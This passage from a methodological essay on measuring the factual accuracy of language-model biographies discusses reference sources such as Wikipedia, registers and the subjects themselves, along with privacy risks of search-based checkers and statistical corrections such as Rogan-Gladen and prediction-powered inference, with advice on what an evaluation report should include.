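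The test still depends on Wikipedia. Before checking the details, the program compares the overview with the subject's Wikipedia description and gives no points if they differ too much. This filter agreed with human judgments only 79% of the time, compared with 88% for the check of the details. The program also skips subjects with fewer than three usable facts or without figures such as page views. The test therefore excludes people with sparse entries, much as FActScore excludes people without an article.

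Professional registers record few facts about each person but can list nearly everyone in a profession. If a country requires dentists to register, a tester can use its register to check whether the dentist Odile Brankaert may practise there. Her absence would be strong evidence that she may not. Wikipedia can't support that conclusion, because nobody expects it to list every dentist. The register can't be used to check claims about her childhood or hobbies, and the tester needs more than her name to be sure of finding the right entry.

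National biographical dictionaries are useful for checking claims about historical figures because experts write and edit them. The *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography* is one of the approved sites in the LLMpedia experiment, but it covers only people who have died, and much of it is behind a paywall that blocks checking programs. Expert editors also don't guarantee balanced coverage, as the gender gap in *Britannica* shows.

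### Asking the person

People know facts about themselves that nobody has published. For *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026), a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, asked language models for his own biography and marked the errors. Of the 33 models in his results table, 13 made no errors and the worst made at least 10.

Some models gave Monperrus's year of birth as 1978 instead of 1981, and others invented awards or placed his doctorate at the wrong university. One described him as interested in photography. A test based on Wikipedia could not have settled that claim, but Monperrus knew at once that it was false.

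He calls his knowledge "perfect" ground truth. That is close to right for his birth and education, but less clear for facts that depend on judgment, such as who deserves credit for a piece of software. Other subjects may also misremember a date, or deny something true because it embarrasses them. Philip Roth knew better than any critic what had inspired his novel, but he was also a party to the dispute.

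The sample of one person is a much bigger limitation. In the ChatGPT biographies that Shafayat and colleagues examined, accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of about 24 points. If it varies as much for the models Monperrus tested, one person's score estimates a model's average accuracy with a margin of error of about 47 points either way. With 200 people, the margin would be about three points. Monperrus's results are therefore good evidence about what each model wrote about him, but they barely show how accurate the model is about people in general.

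Monperrus considers himself representative of people who aren't famous. However, he has published research and software, and he knows of nobody else with his name, so he was easier for models to describe accurately than most private people. He also counted errors without adjusting for length. The longest biography was eight times as long as the shortest and had the most errors, while the shortest had none. His counts can't be converted to true precision, p, because they don't include the number of true claims.

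People can use a language model to check new biographies of themselves instead of marking each one by hand. Monperrus gave five models his list of known false statements and asked them which ones appeared in each biography. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with an F1 score of 0.93, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.29. This method can only detect errors that are already on the list.

Colleagues and other experts can help when the subject has died or has a reason to mislead. They may know more about Brankaert's dykes than about her family life, and they can be wrong. *DeepFact* compared its checker with three existing sets of human-labeled claims and attributed some of the disagreements to errors in the labels or to ambiguous claims.

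### What OpenAI uses

OpenAI has used several of these references in turn. Its system card for the o1 model describes PersonQA as "questions and publicly available facts about people", without naming the source of the facts. Each question has a prepared answer, as in SimpleQA, so thin Wikipedia articles can't lower the score. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* reports that o1 gave false answers 16% of the time on PersonQA, o3 33% and o4-mini 48%.

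Such rates depend partly on how often a model declines to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, which covers all kinds of subjects. There, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered slightly fewer correctly, 22%, but only 26% incorrectly, because it declined to answer about half of them.

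OpenAI switched to a checker with web access for GPT-5, and Aigazine reports that it also used one for GPT-5.2. According to that report, GPT-5.2 Thinking made incorrect claims in about 0.8% of cases on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The prompts weren't only about people, and the accuracy of this result depends on the evidence the checker could find.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) both report tests on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. The tests measure how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the error the user reported. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the first measure and significantly better on the second.

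User reports can reveal errors that no website would expose. If Brankaert's daughter asks ChatGPT about her mother, she will notice a wrong date even if a web search can't establish the right one. But users report only the errors they notice, and they can be mistaken. OpenAI warns that the conversations are especially prone to errors, so the results aren't error rates for ordinary use. The sections on hallucinations in the two cards don't mention PersonQA or give separate results for claims about people. They also don't identify the source used to judge whether a statement that no user flagged is an error.

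### Privacy

One advantage of checking against Wikipedia is that testers can download the whole encyclopedia and look up anyone without telling an outside company whose biography they are checking.

VeriScore sends every claim to Google through a company called Serper. If a model falsely writes that the dentist Odile Brankaert was convicted of fraud, the query contains her name and the accusation. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, SAFE made an average of 107 searches per answer, so checking one biography of a private person could send out dozens of claims about her life. LLMpedia's method reveals less because it searches only for the subject's name.

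The evidence a checker collects can also be intrusive. A private person's employer, home town and relatives may each appear on a different public page, and a careful checker puts them together in one file. This helps to distinguish people with the same name, which makes the check more accurate, but it also creates a profile that didn't exist before. In the European Union, data protection law can apply to such a profile even if every fact in it was already public.

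Publishing the results can do further harm. If a public dataset contains the false fraud claim, people could read it and other models could be trained on it, even if the dataset labels it false. Monperrus could accept this risk when he published the mistakes about his own life, but a tester shouldn't accept it for the dentist.

Removing names from the data protects people but can make claims about them impossible to check. OpenAI's system cards describe the flagged conversations as "de-identified". If that includes removing the name of the person a conversation is about, a checker can't look up claims about a private individual and has to rely on what the user reported.

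Testers can reduce the risk by searching a stored collection of web pages on their own computers. Zheng and colleagues used a local search system like this to train EAVer, mainly to make the results repeatable. For private people, the safest approach is to recruit volunteers who check their own biographies and decide which claims testers may search for or publish. Volunteers won't be typical of everyone, but if testers left private people out altogether, they would never learn how often models make false claims about them.

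## Correcting and reporting a score

A model may be right 80% of the time even if Wikipedia supports only 41% of its claims. To find the true figure, a tester needs information that Wikipedia doesn't contain, and the most direct way to get it is to check some of the claims by hand. Without hand checks, a tester can still set limits on the true figure by sorting the claims under three labels.

### Upper and lower bounds

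Assume that everything in the article is correct and that the checker reads it correctly. Every supported claim is then true and every refuted claim is false, so only the unverifiable ones are in doubt. If U is the unverifiable share, true precision must lie in the range

$$S \le p \le S + U$$

The lower end applies if all the unverifiable claims are false, and the upper end if they are all true. For gpt-5-mini's articles in LLMpedia, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims and 30.5% were unverifiable, so p is between 68.4% and 98.9%.

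With only two labels, the upper end of the range is always 100%, because any unsupported claim might be true. Reporting contradicted claims separately can narrow the range. For the small PleIAs model with 42% of its claims supported and 11% contradicted, the range is 42% to 89%.

Such ranges are often too wide to rank models. On the subjects that three models had all written about for LLMpedia, p was between about 89% and 99% for gpt-5-mini and between about 79% and 96% for Llama-3.3-70B, so both models could have been right 93% of the time.

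The bounds also change if the checker makes mistakes. The companion paper *LLMPEDIA* describes a human review of 99 labels, 33 each of supported, refuted and unverifiable. The reviewer judged 37 claims supported, 24 refuted and 38 unverifiable, and so disagreed with at least nine of the 33 refutations. This hardly matters for gpt-5-mini, since the checker refuted so few of its claims. If the checker for the PleIAs model were equally unreliable, that model's upper bound would rise from 89% to about 92%.

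### Solving the formula for true precision

A tester who knows claim coverage, c, and the false-credit rate, e, can do better than a range. Rearranging S = pc + (1 − p)e gives

$$p = \frac{S - e}{c - e}$$

In the earlier example, S was 41%, c was 0.5 and e was 0.05. The formula gives 0.36 / 0.45, or 80%, which is the true precision the example started from.

Epidemiologists have used the same correction for decades. Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which shows that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease. In this analogy, a true claim corresponds to a person with the disease, and a supported claim to a positive test. Claim coverage corresponds to the test's sensitivity, the share of sick people who test positive. The false-credit rate corresponds to 1 minus its specificity,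 the share of healthy people who test negative. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction in this form for language models that grade other models' answers.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, correct an estimate of HIV prevalence among 225 pregnant women in an East African study. Twelve of them, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's sensitivity of 94.1% and specificity of 96.9% lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty came from the specificity, because an earlier study had measured it on only 32 uninfected people.

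False positives caused most of the error in the HIV example, whereas missing facts are the main problem with Wikipedia. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect grader scores weak models too high and strong ones too low. Under the formula, the raw score is too low when p is above e / (1 − c + e) and too high when p is below it. With c at 0.5 and e at 0.05, that threshold is 9%, so the Wikipedia score would be too low for almost every model.

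#### A small error in c

The corrected figure depends heavily on c. The table keeps S at 41% and e at 0.05.

| Assumed claim coverage, c | Corrected true precision |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 103% (impossible) |
| 0.45 | 90% |
| 0.50 | 80% |
| 0.60 | 65% |
| 0.70 | 55% |

A tester who guesses that c is between 0.45 and 0.6 knows only that the model is right between 65% and 90% of the time. The false-credit rate, e, matters much less. With c at 0.5, raising e from 0 to 0.1 lowers the estimate only from 82% to 77.5%.

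The impossible value in the first row rules out a claim coverage of 0.4. Similarly, Lewis and Torgerson (2012) explain in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* that if the corrected prevalence from a medical test is negative or above 100%, the assumed error rates must be wrong for that population.

Sampling error can also produce impossible results, and correction doesn't work when the checker flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked AI agents handling transactions and flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. With a raw rate of zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number, however well the tester knows the error rates.

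#### Why Wikipedia can't reveal its own coverage

The tester observes S but needs three numbers, p, c and e. A third label adds one observation, the share of claims the checker refutes, but also two unknowns: how often the checker refutes true claims and how often it refutes false ones.

More sources can help in principle. Lewis and Torgerson explain that if three medical tests make their mistakes independently, the pattern of positive and negative results is enough to estimate the prevalence and all six error rates. A tester who used Wikipedia, a newspaper archive and a web search as the three tests couldn't rely on those estimates, because the sources don't fail independently. All three probably lack the names of Odile Brankaert's daughters, so a true claim about them would look false. All three also once supported the false claim that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster.

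### Checking a sample by hand

The practical remedy is to find out how many claims with each label are true. The tester draws random samples of supported and unsupported claims and has people check them against wider evidence, such as newspapers, registers and local-language sources. If a is the share of supported claims that turn out to be true, and b the share of unsupported claims that do,

$$p = S\,a + (1 - S)\,b$$

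Suppose a model made 10,000 claims, of which Wikipedia supported 4,100. The checkers examine 100 supported claims and find 98 true. They examine 200 unsupported claims and find 136 true. True precision is then about 0.41 × 0.98 + 0.59 × 0.68, or 80%, with a margin of error of about four points either way. (All margins of error in this section are for 95% confidence and treat the claims as independent.)

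The raw score of 78% (234 true claims out of 300 checked) is too low because unsupported claims make up two thirds of the sample but only 59% of the model's claims. It makes sense to check more of the unsupported claims, since there is more doubt about them, as long as the score weights each group by its share of the model's claims. The sample should also be spread over many biographies, because a model that confuses two people will get many claims wrong at once.

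Checkers will be unable to settle some claims. Suppose that 126 of the 200 unsupported claims were true, 54 were false and 20 remained unsettled. Counting those 20 as false gives a true precision of 77%, and counting them as true gives 83%. The tester should report both figures. This range is still much narrower than the 41% to 100% range from the two Wikipedia labels alone.

#### An audit of 300 claims

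Amatya and colleagues carried out such an audit of the program that checked their models' claims against web search results. Two of the researchers independently labeled 300 claims, 50 from each of six models, without seeing the program's verdicts. They judged each claim using only the original question, the surrounding sentences and up to ten search results, not their own knowledge.

The two annotators gave the same label to 203 claims. Among these, they agreed with 97% of the program's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. The search results supported about a third of the claims the program had marked as unsupported.

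These rates give a rough idea of how much a correction can change a score. The untrained model made 27.6 claims per biography, and the program accepted 12.0 of them, or 43%. The 35.1% reported for this model is an average over biographies. If 97% of the 12.0 accepted claims and 35% of the 15.6 rejected ones had support, the total would be about 17.1 claims, or 62%.

This is an illustration, not a corrected result. The researchers balanced the sample by relevance as well as by verdict, so half of the claims were ones that another program had labeled irrelevant, probably a larger share than in an ordinary biography. A third of the sample came from questions that didn't ask for a biography, and the claims came from all six models, including one that wrote about three words per biography. The two rates also leave out claims the annotators disagreed on, which were probably harder. The published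 percentages imply that the 203 claims included only about 80 rejections, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 56% to 68%.

The annotators judged whether the search results supported a claim, not whether it was true. When they couldn't tell, the claim counted as unsupported. The audit therefore corrects the program's mistakes in reading the search results, but it can't account for facts missing from the web.

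The annotators also reviewed the program's Wikipedia verdicts, using passages from each person's article. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 76% of the program's acceptances and 78% of its rejections. The program's acceptances were thus much less reliable when it used Wikipedia passages, so an audit of one reference can't replace an audit of another.

#### A separate sample for each model

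Measuring c and e once and using them for every model saves hand checks, but it can rank the models in the wrong order. In the earlier example, one model had a true precision of 80% and a claim coverage of 0.5, and the other had 70% and 0.9. Their scores against Wikipedia were 41% and 64.5%. If a tester measures c on the second model and uses 0.9 for both, the corrected figures are 42% and 70%. The more accurate model still appears far worse, and calling the figures "corrected" makes readers more likely to trust the wrong ranking.

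Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions, with larger models as graders. He measured each grader's quality by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or c − e. For biology answers, one grader's J was 0.38 for Qwen but 0.09 for Gemma, hardly better than chance. When he used shared error rates in biology, he got one comparison that ranked the better model below the worse one with confidence. Because the correction divides by J, a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

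Lee and colleagues defend reusing a grader's error rates on a second test if the grader treats true answers the same way in both tests, and false answers too. The rates then carry over even when one test contains many more true answers. That assumption may be reasonable for a grader with a complete answer key, but it is a poor one for Wikipedia, whose coverage depends on which details a model mentions and how famous the people are. For the same reason, a comparison of men and women needs enough hand checks in each group. Edwards and colleagues likewise apply the correction separately to each group unless the error rates are the same.

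### Combining hand checks with automatic labels

A tester may have 300 hand-checked claims and automatic labels for 10,000 more. The automatic labels give a more precise estimate, but it is biased, unlike the estimate from the hand checks. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) shows the danger of relying on the automatic labels with an example in which a model's true accuracy is 73.3%, but an automatic grader accepts 70% of its answers on average. With 5,000 automatic labels, the estimate is so precise that it practically rules out the true accuracy.

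Prediction-powered inference, a method introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses the small set to measure the bias of the large one. The tester takes the average of the automatic labels and adds the average difference between the hand checks and the automatic labels for the same claims. In the notation used here,

$$\hat{p} = S_{\text{large}} + (p_{\text{small}} - S_{\text{small}})$$

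Suppose Wikipedia supports 41% of the 10,000 claims. In a random sample of 300 other claims, Wikipedia supports 42%, but the checkers find that 80% are true. Wikipedia's score was 38 points too low in the sample, so adding 38 to 41 gives an estimate of 79%. The hand-checked claims must be a random sample of the same kind of claims, but the automatic labels don't have to be accurate. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the "difference estimator".

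The gain in precision does depend on accurate labels. If the automatic label and the truth often differ, the correction itself is noisy, and the result can be worse than ignoring the automatic labels. A later version by Angelopoulos and coauthors (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore adds a weight, λ, that can reduce the influence of the automatic labels:

$$\hat{p} = p_{\text{small}} + \lambda\,(S_{\text{large}} - S_{\text{small}})$$

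Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves only the hand checks. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. In the example, the best λ is about 0.3, which gives an estimate of 80 + 0.3 × (41 − 42), or 79.7%.

The table shows each method's margin of error for a model with a true precision of 80%, again with 300 hand checks and 10,000 automatic labels. One checker uses Wikipedia, with c at 0.5 and e at 0.05. The other is a hypothetical, better checker that accepts 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones.

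| Method | Wikipedia checker, points | Better checker, points |
|---|---|---|
| Hand checks alone | ±4.5 | ±4.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with c and e from the hand checks | ±11.7 | ±3.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.8 | ±2.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | ±4.2 | ±2.7 |

With the Wikipedia checker, adding 10,000 automatic labels to the 300 hand checks barely improves the estimate under one of the three methods and makes it worse under the other two. The Rogan-Gladen correction does worst because a small error in c has a large effect on p. Lee and colleagues saw a similar pattern with real graders. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven language models they tested as graders was accurate enough for the correction to beat the same number of human labels alone.

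Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods mathematically in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They showed that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. For yes-or-no labels, prediction-powered inference with the best λ is also equivalent to estimating the share of true claims for each label and reweighting, as in the formula with a and b. A tester who finds that formula easier to explain can therefore use it without losing precision.

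The more closely the automatic labels track the hand checks, the fewer hand checks the tester needs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the two kinds of label. For the Wikipedia checker in the table, the reduction is about 13%, so the tester would need about 260 hand checks instead of 300. For the better checker, it is about 67%, so about 100 would be enough.

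With few hand checks and weakly correlated labels, the tuned method can do worse than using the hand checks alone, because the tester has to estimate λ from the same small sample. *PPI++* describes its method as "essentially never worse", but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that this holds only for large samples.

A tester who uses Wikipedia should therefore spend any extra money on more hand checks before running the automatic checker on more biographies. No statistical method can make the result more accurate than the hand checks, which depend on the evidence people can find.

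### What to report

A reader can interpret a score only if the report describes the reference and the people as well as the model. The table shows what a report might include for an invented test of what a model says about members of parliament.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Edition and date | English Wikipedia, copied on 1 November 2026; the checker searched the whole article |
| Choice of people | 1,000 drawn at random from the members of five parliaments; 820 had an article |
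| Article length | Median of 640 words; half of the articles had between 300 and 1,400 |
| Refusals | The model declined 90 of the 820 requests |
| Number of claims | 10,000 in 730 biographies |
| Three labels | 41% supported, 3% refuted, 56% unverifiable |
| Bounds | True precision between 41% and 97% if the article and the checker are right |
| Audit | 300 claims checked by hand; 98% of the supported and 68% of the unsupported ones were true |
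| Corrected score | 80%, plus or minus 4 points |
| Women | 38% supported; 79% after correction, plus or minus 6 points |
| Men | 43% supported; 81% after correction, plus or minus 5 points |

The report should list the 180 members without an article separately, or at least state that the score doesn't cover them. It should also name the sources the checkers used and state how often the checkers agreed with each other and how many claims they couldn't settle. Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting claim counts, refusal rates, and a version of the score that leaves out irrelevant claims.

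The report should also state whether the score is an average over claims or over biographies. In their study, the figure for the untrained model is either 43% or 35.1%, depending only on that choice. The correction has to weight the hand-checked claims the same way.

It is best to print the raw and corrected scores side by side, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. That study used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. It reports the grader's sensitivity (87.1%) and specificity (96.8%), and gives each result with and without the Rogan-Gladen correction. Readers can see that the correction changed the figure for pairs of AI reviewers by less than one point and did not change the main conclusions. In the invented test of members of parliament, the correction nearly doubles the score and shrinks the gap between women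 and men from five points to two, well within the margin of error.
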